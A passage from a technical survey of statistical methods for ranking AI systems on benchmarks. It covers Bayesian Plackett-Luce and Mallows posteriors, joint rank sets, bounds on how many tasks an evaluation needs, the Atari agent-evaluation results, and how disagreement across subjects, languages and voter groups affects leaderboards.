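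The researchers compared three priors on another problem to see how much the choice mattered. One treated all algorithms equally, one favoured those that had done best in the data, and one favoured those that had done worst. The results were almost the same, even with only 11 runs. Algorithms that had never won still received a positive chance of winning, which Calvo and colleagues attribute to the Plackett-Luce model rather than the prior. An algorithm's strength depends on its lower places as well as its wins, so one that often comes second will get some chance of coming first.

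When they pooled the 12 harder problems at the largest size, every interval was narrower than 0.05, but the estimates were so close that no algorithm was clearly the best. They conclude that the algorithms perform equally well there, but the figures show only that their chances are similar on average over the 12 problems. This could also happen if different algorithms lead on different problems.

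On 11 easier problems, the greedy hill climber came out best both when the analysis used all the runs and when it used each algorithm's median result per problem, but the intervals were much narrower with all the runs. The first analysis compares the algorithms on a random run of a random problem, and the second compares their typical results on a random problem. For someone choosing an algorithm for a new problem, the wider intervals from the medians better reflect the uncertainty, because 11 runs on one problem give little information about results on the next.

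### Posterior distributions for Mallows

The unknowns in the Mallows model are the reference ordering and φ. Vitelli and colleagues put a prior on both and use MCMC to estimate quantities that are hard to get from maximum likelihood, such as the probability that an item belongs in the top five.

A simple version of the walk proposes a small change to the reference ordering, such as swapping two adjacent items. The walk accepts the change if it does not raise the total Kendall distance to the observed rankings, and accepts it with probability $\phi^{\Delta}$ if it raises the distance by Δ. It then updates φ while holding the ordering fixed, and repeats.

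The invented benchmark has only 24 possible orderings, so one can calculate the posterior exactly, without a random walk. The prior is uniform over the orderings and over φ. The table gives the probability that each system holds each position in the reference ordering.

| System | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 57% | 27% | 7% |
| C | 7% | 27% | 57% | 10% |
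| D | 2% | 4% | 12% | 82% |

A is in the top two with probability 94% and B with probability 67%. Adding up the probabilities of the orderings that place one system above another gives 88% for A over B and 67% for B over C. The probability that A ranks above D is 96%, compared with 100% from the bootstrap.

Uncertainty about φ also affects these probabilities. If the analyst fixes φ at its maximum likelihood estimate of about 0.37, the probability that A is first rises from 82% to 95%, and the probability of the complete ordering A B C D rises from 49% to 66%. Both rise because fixing φ excludes much larger values, which are also compatible with the five tasks but would make them weak evidence about the ordering.

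With many systems, the random walk can fail without any obvious sign. *Pseudo-Mallows for Efficient Probabilistic Preference Learning* (2022) reports that it converges slowly and can get stuck, because the posterior has several peaks. A walk stuck near one ordering will make that ordering look more certain than it is. A sensible check is to start several walks from very different orderings and compare their results.

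An analyst who needs to publish one ordering must also decide how to summarise the draws. The software package *BayesMallows* (2019) can report the single most probable ordering. It can also fill the positions in turn, first with the item most likely to be first, then with the remaining item most likely to be in the top two, and so on. The results can differ, as in the earlier case where three tasks ranked A B C and two ranked B C A. With φ at 0.8, the most probable ordering is A B C, but the second method gives B A C.

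### Separate intervals and the whole ordering

The table of positions gives a probability of at least 93% to each of four statements: A is first or second, B is in the top three, C is not first, and D is third or fourth. The probability that all four are true is only 83%, because each can be false in orderings where the others are true. The smallest set of complete orderings with a total probability of at least 90% contains eight of the 24.

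The chance of at least one error grows with the number of systems. Ten independent 95% intervals all contain their true values only about 60% of the time. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2023) gives a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm among 100 independent significance tests at the 5% level when there are no real differences. For the 190 pairs among twenty systems, the Bonferroni correction keeps the overall error rate to at most 5% by testing each pair at 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. This threshold is usually stricter than necessary because comparisons that involve the same systems are not independent.

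Posterior draws avoid the correction because each draw contains a complete ordering. The probability of a joint statement is the share of draws in which every part of it is true. The analyst needs the saved draws to calculate this, and can't recover the 83% from the published table of positions or from a chart with one interval per system.

The appropriate statement of uncertainty depends on the decision. Someone who cares about only one system's position can use the individual interval for that system. Printing an interval for every system on a leaderboard encourages readers to compare all of them at once, so the publisher should use joint intervals or say clearly that the intervals are not joint.

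### When a lead is too small to matter

A system that wins 1,020 of 2,000 tasks has the same probability of being better than its rival, 0.81, as one that wins 12 of 20. In the larger test, however, the win rate is almost certainly close to 51%, and few users would care about such a small lead. Wainer proposes treating two systems as equivalent in practice if the probability that one beats the other is between 0.45 and 0.55, a range he calls the region of practical equivalence. He admits that its limits are somewhat arbitrary.

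The posterior gives the probability that the true win rate lies in this region. This probability is 25% for 12 wins out of 20 and more than 99.9% for 1,020 out of 2,000. The 20 comparisons were too few to show whether the systems differ in practice, while the 2,000 show that they hardly differ. A significance test would find no significant difference in either case.

Wainer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the number of datasets on which each algorithm beats each of the others. The log-strengths share a normal prior whose spread is estimated from the data, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. In one example with five classifiers and 20 datasets, XGBoost beat a support vector machine on 11 datasets, lost on 8 and tied on 1. XGBoost's estimated chance of a win was 0.56, the probability that it was better was 0.82, and the probability that the two were practically equivalent was 0.37.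 There is good reason to prefer XGBoost if both methods are equally easy to adopt, but little reason to switch to it if that takes extra work.

The 0.82 is higher than this pair's own record justifies. Wainer counts the tie as a win for both, so the record is 12 wins to 9, which alone would give 0.74 with a uniform prior. The model also uses results against the other three classifiers, and XGBoost did better against some of them. In repeated experiments, Wainer found that verdicts about three algorithms became more confident when the model included all 16 instead of only those three. Some of this added confidence may come from real information from shared opponents, but the model also relies on rank breaking, which makes the results look too certain.

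#### Letting systems share a rank

Under ordinary continuous priors, two systems' strengths are never exactly equal, so the posterior always puts one above the other. Pearce and Erosheva use a prior that allows exact equality by dividing the systems into groups and giving each group one strength. The random walk occasionally splits a group or merges two neighbouring ones, so it estimates the number of groups together with the strengths. In an earlier Mallows version, the analyst had to fix the number and sizes of the groups in advance.

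Applied to the 1,230 games of the 2023–24 National Basketball Association season, the model gave an 80% probability that the 30 teams formed between six and nine groups. Boston, Oklahoma City, Denver and Minnesota appeared to share first place. No team had more than a 3.7% probability of standing alone. On a leaderboard, a shared first place would be easier to read than four overlapping intervals.

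A shared rank can mean that two systems are equal or that there is too little data to tell them apart. Whether systems share a rank also depends on the prior, which Pearce and Erosheva set to encourage grouping in the basketball example because single games provide little information. In their simulations, the model almost never merged systems that differed, but neighbouring groups differed in strength by a factor of four, which gives the stronger system an 80% win rate. The top systems on an AI leaderboard are often much closer, so an evaluator should check whether the groups change under a prior that discourages merging.

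### Rank sets that need fewer assumptions

Every probability from a Plackett-Luce or Mallows posterior depends on the model and the prior. Rank sets are instead ranges of positions, one for each system, built so that they contain the true positions in at least, say, 95% of repeated evaluations. To build a system's rank set, the analyst finds which other systems are clearly better and which are clearly worse. If two of 12 systems are clearly better and seven are clearly worse, the system's rank set is third to fifth.

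Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, build such sets from many comparisons by an AI judge and a few by people. They want to rank models by how often people prefer a model's answers to those of another model picked at random. AI judgments are cheap but may be biased, so the method uses the human comparisons to estimate the bias and subtract it. Suppose the AI judge prefers a model's answers 60% of the time overall. On the smaller set that people also judged, the AI judge prefers them 58% of the time and people prefer them 53% of the time. In its simplest form, the method subtracts this five-point difference from the 60%, giving 55%.

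It then calculates a joint confidence region for all the corrected win rates that accounts for the errors in both sets of judgments. One model is clearly better than another if its win rate is higher everywhere in this region. Because the region is joint, the rank sets hold for all models at once.

The method assumes nothing about the distribution of human preferences, so they need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, and A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A. It does assume that the comparisons are independent draws from fixed distributions. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so with a finite number of human comparisons, the chance of covering all the true positions may fall below the stated level.

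The researchers tested it on 12 language models with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with 6,336 comparisons, and used human votes on all the comparisons as a benchmark. The most frequent position differed from the benchmark for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two, with GPT-4's judgments alone, and for 3 with GPT-4's judgments and 990 human votes. Using only GPT-4's judgments also gave less uncertain positions, but these reflect GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

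Chandra and Xie aim for a guarantee that holds for any amount of data. Their method covers several kinds of model, including Plackett-Luce when people choose a favourite from small sets. Each choice can be pictured as a random number between 0 and 1 landing on a line divided in proportion to the options' strengths. The random numbers are unobserved, but their distribution is known, so one can define a region that contains them 95% of the time. The method keeps the set of all rankings that could have produced the observed choices with numbers from that region. This set includes the true ranking whenever the actual random numbers are in the region.

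This argument needs no prior or large-sample approximation, so it holds even with little data. But it assumes that the model is correct, and it can fail if a system is erratic or if groups of tasks have different orderings. Chatzi and colleagues assume no model of preferences, but their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

The Plackett-Luce version also doesn't guarantee the promised coverage. As described, it sorts the random numbers and gives each its own 95% range. These ranges are separate rather than joint, so with hundreds of numbers, the chance that all of them stay within their ranges is below 95%. The simulations that check coverage use other kinds of data, so they don't show how much this matters.

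In an example with ten jokes, Chandra and Xie compared their rank sets with those from a bootstrap method for the same model. With ten users, their sets contained 5.6 positions on average and the bootstrap's 7.0. With 80 users, the averages were 1.8 and 3.0. Narrower sets are better only if they contain the true positions at the stated rate. Each user chose a favourite from each of the 120 possible sets of three jokes, so the ten-user dataset has 1,200 choices but reflects the tastes of only ten people. The calculation treats those choices as independent, which probably makes both methods' sets too narrow.

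## How many tasks does a reliable ordering need?

Rank sets and posterior probabilities describe a completed evaluation, but a planner needs to know beforehand how many tasks to run. Under the Mallows model, a short calculation gives a number that is always enough if the tasks are independent and the planner can guess φ.

If each pair of systems is in the right order on most tasks, the Kemeny ranking is the reference ordering. The planner therefore only needs enough tasks to make a wrong majority unlikely for every pair. The hardest pairs are neighbours in the reference ordering. A task puts neighbours in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 62.5% at φ = 0.6, compared with 70% for systems two places apart.

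For a given pair, let a task count as +1 if it has the two systems in the right order and −1 if it does not. The expected value is then at least

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1+\phi}-\frac{\phi}{1+\phi} = \frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}.$$

The majority is wrong or tied only if the average over n tasks is zero or less, which means that it has fallen at least δ short of its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent, bounded results can stray that far. For results between −1 and +1, the probability is at most $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. The probability that at least one of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs has a wrong or tied majority is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs. To keep that sum below ε, it is enough to have

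$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{m(m-1)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Eight systems form 28 pairs. For 95% confidence, ε is 0.05 and the logarithm is ln 560, or 6.33. At φ = 0.3, δ is 0.54 and 44 tasks are enough. At φ = 0.6, δ is 0.25 and 203 tasks are enough. A planner who only wants to know which system is best can count the seven pairs that include it instead of all 28, which lowers the task counts to 35 and 159.

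These numbers are sufficient but larger than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. With exact binomial probabilities for each pair, 19 tasks are enough at φ = 0.3 and 93 at φ = 0.6. Lanctot and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of 50 task rankings for 8 systems and computed the Kemeny ranking of each set. At φ = 0.3, it matched the reference ordering every time. At φ = 0.6, another ordering had a better Kemeny score than the reference ordering in 178 sets, or 17.8%. The binomial calculation gives nearly the same figure, because after 50 tasks each of the seven neighbouring pairs has a 2.6% chance of a wrong majority, and these chances add up to 18%.

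### More systems, few more tasks

At φ = 0.6, each additional task multiplies the bound on a pair's error by 0.969. Doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and about 44 more tasks make up for that, whether the number of systems rises from 8 to 16 or from 400 to 800. The sufficient number therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of systems. It depends much more on φ:

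| Systems | Pairs | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.6 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 44 | 203 | 4,569 |
| 16 | 120 | 54 | 250 | 5,620 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 77 | 354 | 7,982 |
| 800 | 319,600 | 109 | 502 | 11,315 |

*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) uses the same argument to prove that logarithmic growth is enough for every method with pairwise majority consistency, which includes the Kemeny ranking and several well-known voting rules. The constant in the proof is too small by a factor of four, because the proof treats results of ±1 as if they spanned an interval of length one instead of two. For 8 systems at φ = 0.6, the constant gives 58 tasks, but about 18% of evaluations of that size would still produce a wrong ordering. The mistake does not affect the logarithmic growth.

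They also prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth. The proof compares the true ordering with the m − 1 orderings that differ from it by one swap of adjacent systems. Such a swap changes the distance to each task ranking by one, so any n task rankings are at least $\phi^n$ times as probable under the true ordering as under a swapped one. A method that reliably returns a swapped ordering when that ordering is true must therefore sometimes return it when the original is true. With too few tasks, the probabilities of these errors add up to more than ε. For 8 systems and 95% confidence, the proof shows that any method needs at least 5 tasks at φ = 0.3 and at least 10 at φ = 0.6. These minimums are far below 19 and 93, but Caragiannis and colleagues show separately that no other method guarantees a given reliability with fewer tasks than the Kemeny ranking with ties broken at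 random.

Ordering systems by how many tasks each one wins outright takes far more tasks. At φ = 0.3, the two weakest of eight systems together win fewer than one task in a thousand, so the evaluator rarely sees evidence about which of them is better. The proof by Caragiannis and colleagues implies that this method needs at least 679 tasks for 95% reliability, while 44 are enough for the Kemeny ranking. With 20 systems, it needs more than 300 million, while 57 are enough for the Kemeny ranking. Recording a longer top group does not solve the problem. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2017) shows that when each judge names an unordered top group of fixed size, the number of judges needed grows exponentially with the number of items, whatever the group's size. If each judge names a group of random size, the growth is only polynomial.

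Not every system has to take every task. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) studies a version of the Mallows model in which each ranking covers only some of the items, and gives matching upper and lower bounds when every pair appears together often enough. The 44 or 203 tasks in the calculation above must then be tasks that both systems in a pair took. If each pair shares only a quarter of the tasks, the evaluation needs about four times as many.

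#### When φ rises with the number of systems

The number of tasks in the table grows slowly because φ is held fixed. In the real rankings that Boehmer and colleagues examined, however, the share of pairs in disagreement stayed about level as the number of items grew. To keep that share constant, 1 − φ has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m, and the sufficient number of tasks then grows roughly as m² ln m. Moving from 8 systems at φ = 0.6 to 80 at φ = 0.93 keeps the share at about a quarter but raises the sufficient number from 203 to more than 16,000. With φ fixed at 0.6, it would rise only to 354. A planner who estimates φ from a pilot with few systems and then evaluates many more could badly underestimate the number of tasks needed.

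### Close systems under Plackett-Luce

With a fixed φ, the Mallows model rules out near-ties, but the Plackett-Luce model does not. The same bound applies, but δ is now $(w_A-w_B)/(w_A+w_B)$ for the closest pair of systems, and it can be as small as one likes. For eight systems and 95% confidence, the sufficient numbers are:

| Win rate in the closest pair | Ratio of strengths | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
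| 62.5% | 1.67 | 203 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 1,266 |
| 52% | 1.08 | 7,910 |
| 51% | 1.04 | 31,640 |
| 50.1% | 1.004 | about 3.2 million |

Halving a small lead between two systems quadruples the number of tasks needed to order them reliably. If the systems are exactly equal, no number of tasks is enough, because there is no correct order.

A planner who fits a Mallows model can miss this. In the earlier three-system example, A beat B on 95% of tasks, B beat C on 55%, and the fitted φ was 0.285. The Mallows calculation gives 27 tasks for 95% confidence. If the true win rates equal the observed ones, a majority of those 27 tasks would favor B over C only about 70% of the time.

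Choosing the comparisons well reduces the number of tests needed, but telling two close systems apart still takes many. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study an evaluator who wants only the strongest system and can choose which ones to run in each test. They scale the strengths so that the strongest system has strength 1. Ruling out a system whose strength is lower by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tests, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove a matching lower bound for any method. The value of 1/Δ² is about 1 if the rivals all have strength 0.01, and 10,000 if they all have strength 0.99.

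The procedure works in phases. It finds a good candidate, tests the remaining systems against it in small groups, and drops any system whose win rate against the candidate is clearly below one half. The margin required to drop a system halves with each phase, so weak systems leave early and most of the tests go to the close contenders. If each test gives the order of the top few systems rather than only the winner, the number of tests needed falls in proportion to the number of places given. The evaluator can also limit the number of tests by accepting any system within a set tolerance of the best, which makes sense when a very small lead would not affect the decision.

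### Ranking methods on simulated tasks

So far each task has given an exact ranking. In practice, an evaluator sees noisy scores and has to decide which systems to run on which tasks and how to combine the results. Lanctot and colleagues studied this problem in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, using Mallows rankings of 8 systems on 50 tasks. In each round, a method chose a task and two systems, received one noisy score for each system, and reported an ordering of all eight. The researchers scored each method by its average error over 10,000 rounds, which rewards finding a good ordering early.

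When all eight places counted, the error was the share of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. When only the top three counted, the error was a weighted average of two shares. The share of the true top three missing from the reported top three had a weight of 5/7, and the share of pairs among the true top three in the wrong order had a weight of 2/7.

The simplest method picked tasks and systems at random and sorted the systems by average score. The others included:

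- UCB, which runs a system more often if its average so far is high or uncertain, and ranks systems by how often it has run them.
- Elo, the chess rating system, in a version that fits Bradley-Terry strengths to all the wins and losses so far.
- Proportional representation, which averages the scores within each task, ranks the systems on each task, and combines those rankings by a voting rule. It can also concentrate on a representative subset of the tasks.
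- Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO), which looks for the ordering that contradicts the fewest observed comparisons.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, introduced the last of these. SCO gives each system a rating θ. Whenever A beats B, it adds a penalty of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_A-\theta_B)/\tau}},$$

where τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if A's rating is far above B's and close to 1 if it is far below. The total is therefore a smooth approximation to the number of contradicted comparisons, which for full rankings is the total Kendall distance that the Kemeny ranking minimises. A computer can reduce this total step by step, even with too many systems for an exact search. Across 865 sets of rankings from a public archive, the average share of pairs on which SCO and the Kemeny ranking disagreed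 was between 0 and 4.3%.

The table gives the average errors in the simulations and on real Atari results.

| Method | φ = 0.3, all 8 | φ = 0.3, top 3 | φ = 0.6, top 3 | Atari, all 8 | Atari, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.260 | 0.242 |
| UCB | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.074 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| Proportional representation | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
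| SCO | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.019 |

In the simulations at φ = 0.3, simple averaging was the best of ten methods when all eight places counted, and it tied with UCB when only the top three counted. At φ = 0.6, proportional representation did best and simple averaging came third. Proportional representation's best setting kept all 50 tasks, so its advantage can't have come from choosing a good subset. Lanctot and colleagues suggest it may have come from averaging within each task before combining the rankings.

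Nash averaging had the worst simulated results. It treats evaluation as a game between a player who picks systems and an opponent who picks tasks. The opponent favours tasks on which the systems score badly, and the rankings on those tasks can be far from the reference ordering. At φ = 0.6, the top-three error of Nash averaging was 0.285.

#### How the simulator made up the scores

For each task, Lanctot and colleagues drew eight true average scores uniformly between 0 and 100 and assigned them to the eight systems in rank order, with the highest going to the system in first place. Each observed score varied around the system's true average with a standard deviation of 20.

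This construction probably favours averaging, although the study does not test that explanation. Eight uniform draws between 0 and 100 are on average 11.1 points apart once sorted. A system therefore gains an average of about 11 points for each place it climbs, whatever the task or position, so its average score over many tasks reflects its average position. Under the Mallows model, average positions follow the reference ordering given enough tasks, so averaging recovers that ordering. Averaging also uses the size of each score, while Elo and SCO use only which system won. All tasks have the same scale and the same noise, so no single task can dominate the average.

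Lanctot and colleagues repeated the simulations with Plackett-Luce task rankings and found consistent results, which shows that the findings do not depend on the Mallows model in particular. But they assigned the scores the same way as before, so the new simulations do not test whether the scores helped averaging.

### The same methods on 57 Atari games

The real data came from *Agent57* (2020), a paper on a game-playing system of that name, which has a table of scores on 57 Atari games for eight players: humans, random play and six learning systems. Lanctot and colleagues rescaled each game so that the lowest average score became 0 and the highest 100, then simulated noisy scores around these averages. They based the noise on the published standard deviations, but the table has none for humans, random play or the system MuZero, so the noise for those three must rest on some further assumption.

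The results nearly reversed. Simple averaging had the largest error of all sixteen methods on both measures, though for the top three its error was only slightly larger than those of UCB and one version of Nash averaging. Its error of 0.260 means it put about 7 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, on average over the run. SCO's error of 0.008 is equivalent to about a quarter of a pair.

A likely reason for the failure is that the average scores themselves rank the players differently from the order the study treated as true. Slow learning is unlikely to explain it, because each player receives about 2,500 scores in 10,000 rounds, or 44 per game, which should bring most of the averages close to their final values.

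The uneven gaps between scores could easily have this effect. On the game Tutankham, if random play is 0 and Agent57 is 100, MuZero scores 20.5 and a version of the system R2D2 scores 20.2. Agent57's lead of about 80 points over MuZero counts as a single place in a ranking, and so could MuZero's lead of 0.3 points over R2D2. On the same scale, Agent57's standard deviation is 146 points, compared with 20 for every system in the simulator. In Skiing, if MuZero is 0 and the same version of R2D2 is 100, Agent57 scores 99 and humans score 98. MuZero's 98-point gap behind humans would equal almost nine places in the simulator.

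The amount of disagreement between games is a less convincing explanation. In 15 of the 57 games (26%), the ranking was at a Kendall distance of 8 or more, out of a possible 28, from the ordering treated as true. A Mallows model for eight systems puts 1.5% of rankings that far away at φ = 0.3 and 39% at φ = 0.6. By this measure, there was less disagreement among the Atari rankings than among those from the noisier simulated tasks, on which averaging still did well. However, the pattern of disagreement may differ, since the 15 games could share a different ordering.

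Atari also has no known true ordering, so Lanctot and colleagues used the Kemeny ranking from the 57 games in its place. Averaging's error of 0.260 therefore measures its disagreement with the Kemeny ranking, and someone who cares about the size of a win could reasonably prefer the average. Using this reference also gives SCO an advantage, because SCO minimises a smoothed version of the total distance that the Kemeny ranking minimises. That advantage does not explain why averaging was so far off, since Elo has a different objective and had an error of only 0.011.

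Another simulation could separate the possible causes by keeping the Mallows rankings, whose true ordering is known, but giving each task's scores the uneven gaps and noise of a real Atari game. If averaging failed there too, the cause would be the scores, not the pattern of disagreement between games or the use of the Kemeny ranking as the truth.

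## Do tasks and judges scatter around one ordering?

The 15 outlying Atari games may have shared an ordering of their own. The basic Mallows and Plackett-Luce models don't allow for this, because they treat the observed rankings as independent draws from one distribution. All tasks are assumed to have the same reference ordering and φ (in Mallows) or the same strengths (in Plackett-Luce), so their rankings differ only by chance. Independence means that, given these parameters, the ranking on one task doesn't help predict the ranking on another, so the likelihood is a product with one factor per ranking.

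If tasks have different orderings, the fitted ordering is a kind of average that may describe few of the tasks. The fitted ordering may be reasonable if tasks are related, but the stated certainty will be too high.

### Variation across subjects and datasets

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) used the results of 15 language models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The results covered 100 questions per subject and 100 variants of the prompt, or 570,000 answers per model. Neuhof and Benjamini compared the models' average accuracy three times, changing only the unit used to compute the standard errors: a single answer, a prompt variant or a subject. They then built a 95% rank set for each model.

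Every model had its own rank when the units were single answers, and the results were similar when the units were prompt variants. When the units were subjects, the rank sets overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The smaller number of subjects does not explain the overlap, because the results for prompts stayed the same when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 of the variants.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on a quarter of the answers. If all 570,000 answers are treated as independent, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. If the difference instead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error across the 57 subjects is 0.66 points. A half-point lead would then be almost no evidence that one model is better, although it would be overwhelming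 evidence if the answers were independent.

The second calculation is the right one for predicting results on new subjects. But a subject's average also depends on which 100 questions it contains, so the wider rank sets don't prove that the subjects have different true orderings. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. The observed rankings in those subjects may differ greatly from the overall ranking without being real evidence against it.

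Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) presents a method for predicting where a system will rank on a new task. The method assumes that tasks are independent draws from one population, but not that they share an ordering. It finds the system's rank set on each task, then sorts the lower and upper limits of these sets separately and cuts off a chosen share at each end.

They applied it to TabArena, which compares 44 prediction models on 51 datasets of tabular data. They cut off about a quarter of each model's observed positions at each end, so each interval is guaranteed to contain the model's position on a new dataset only 45% of the time. Intervals with 95% coverage would be much wider. Some positions were still clearly stable. Models that predict from the most similar known examples consistently ranked at the bottom.

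Two of the top models, RealMLP and CAT, had identical intervals for different reasons. CAT had wide rank sets on most datasets, while RealMLP had narrow sets on some and wide ones on others. A wide interval can therefore mean that single datasets provide little information about a model's position, or that its position really changes between datasets. A single Mallows φ also combines these two sources of variation.

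### Voters with different needs

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that people want different things from a language model, such as brevity or thoroughness, so one quality score can misrepresent many of them. They give an example with six systems and two populations of users:

| Population | Users' rankings |
|---|---|
| First | 60% ABCDEF, 40% FEDCBA |
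| Second | 10% each: ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

For every pair of systems, 60% of users in each population prefer the one that comes first alphabetically, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks the systems ABCDEF in both cases. If each user tries the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three systems they like least.

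No method of analysing the paired votes can tell these populations apart if each vote comes from a different, anonymous user. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues more generally that an even split between two answers could come from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference but must choose. Anonymous two-way votes look the same in both cases, so a better estimator cannot recover the difference.

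Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. The top k systems pass if, for every system outside the group, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k members. The top three in the first population fail because 40% of users prefer F to all three, which exceeds the limit of one third.

To see whether this matters in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They computed the Bradley-Terry ranking of 20 language models in each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then used these rankings as the reference orderings of 20 Mallows models, weighted by the number of votes in each category. The overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five at φ = 0.1, for only the top five at φ = 0.5, and never at φ = 0.9. In this simulation, one ranking served most groups fairly well. But the simulation treats differences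 between users with the same kind of prompt as random noise, and those users may want different things.

Their alternative rankings passed at every cutoff. However, the method requires each user to make a series of comparisons, and a system may rank high because it serves people whom the systems above it do not, even if it is not strong on average.

#### Votes in 116 languages

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for conflicting groups in real Arena votes. Their data contained 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 language models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 more to subsets grouped by language, language family, task type or combinations of these.

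The overall ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about one vote in ten. Some models' positions also varied widely between rankings. Grok-4 was third overall but last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the apparent noise is a mixture of internally consistent but conflicting groups, and that language matters most.

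That is plausible, since a model may write much better English than Thai, but much of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This only means that the less popular model in each pair received 36% of the votes overall. A single population in which the better model wins 64% of the time would produce the same figure.

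*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) suggests that when new votes are predicted poorly, there may be several types of user. But votes are also hard to predict when the systems are nearly equal, and Arena deliberately matches models of similar rank more often.

The group rankings predicted votes much more confidently, but Moondra and colleagues tested them on the same votes they had used to fit them. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, while a ranking of 52 models has 51 free strengths. With so few votes, even coin flips would produce large gaps between models and predictions that look excellent. Groups of randomly chosen votes showed smaller gaps, but this comparison is fair only if those groups were equally small.

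They also selected five rankings that together cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five gives its winner a high enough probability. This test is very easy to pass. Any ranking with large gaps between models, combined with its reverse, would cover every vote, and five unrelated rankings with large gaps would cover about 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. The result therefore does not show that users fall into five groups. A better test would be to hold back some votes in each language and check whether that language's own ranking predicts them better than the overall one.

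#### Strengths that depend on the prompt

Splitting votes into hundreds of groups leaves few votes in each. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, instead let each system's log-strength change gradually with measured properties of the prompt. With one property x, such as length, the model is

$$\ln w_i(x) = a_i + b_i x.$$

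Suppose A's log-strength is 0.6 − 0.001x and B's is 0.2 + 0.001x, where x is the prompt length in tokens (words or parts of words). A wins 60% of votes on very short prompts, 50% at 200 tokens and 31% at 600. A single strength for each system would hide this reversal. Votes on prompts of every length help estimate the same few parameters, so this method needs less data than fitting a separate ranking for each length.

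Avelar Menendez and colleagues illustrated the model with five older language models from a dataset of about 55,000 Arena votes. The estimated order changed with prompt length. The rank sets were narrow for short prompts but so wide for long ones that the data no longer supported any order among several of the models.

Two straight lines cross at most once, so this version cannot describe a system that is better than another on short and long prompts but worse in between. An analyst can add curved terms, but every system then needs more parameters.

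### When a single ordering makes sense

A company that must choose one chatbot for all its customers needs an average over those customers, however much they disagree. Which system would win more votes from this population has a definite answer even in the 60/40 example, where A beats every other system. Average accuracy over a stated mix of subjects is also definite, but it applies only to that mix, so a leaderboard should include a description of the mix.

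A single ordering can also be stable when the tasks resemble each other. The 100 prompt variants in MMLU barely changed the order of the models, for instance. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tested when several measures of performance lead to a consistent ordering. They used MMLU results from HELM, a project that reports several metrics for each language model. Each metric ranks the models on each subject, and the majority of metrics decides each pair. Three conditions guarantee that these majorities form a ranking, though the first two need an odd number of metrics:

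- **Single-peaked:** the systems can stand in a line, perhaps from fastest to most accurate, so that each metric has one favourite and ranks systems lower the further they are from it on either side.
- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more systems splits into two blocks, and every metric ranks one block entirely above the other. Metrics may differ on which block is on top.
- **Distance-restricted:** no two metrics disagree on more than one pair of systems.

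On human aging, for example, accuracy ranked three models B A C, speed ranked them C A B, and brevity ranked them A C B. A different model came first on each metric, but the rankings are single-peaked along the line B, A, C. The majority ranking is A C B.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models, most of them with three to five members. They used four metrics of accuracy and two of efficiency, which were running time and length of output. For groups of three metrics, the conditions held in these shares of cases:

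| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majorities form a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
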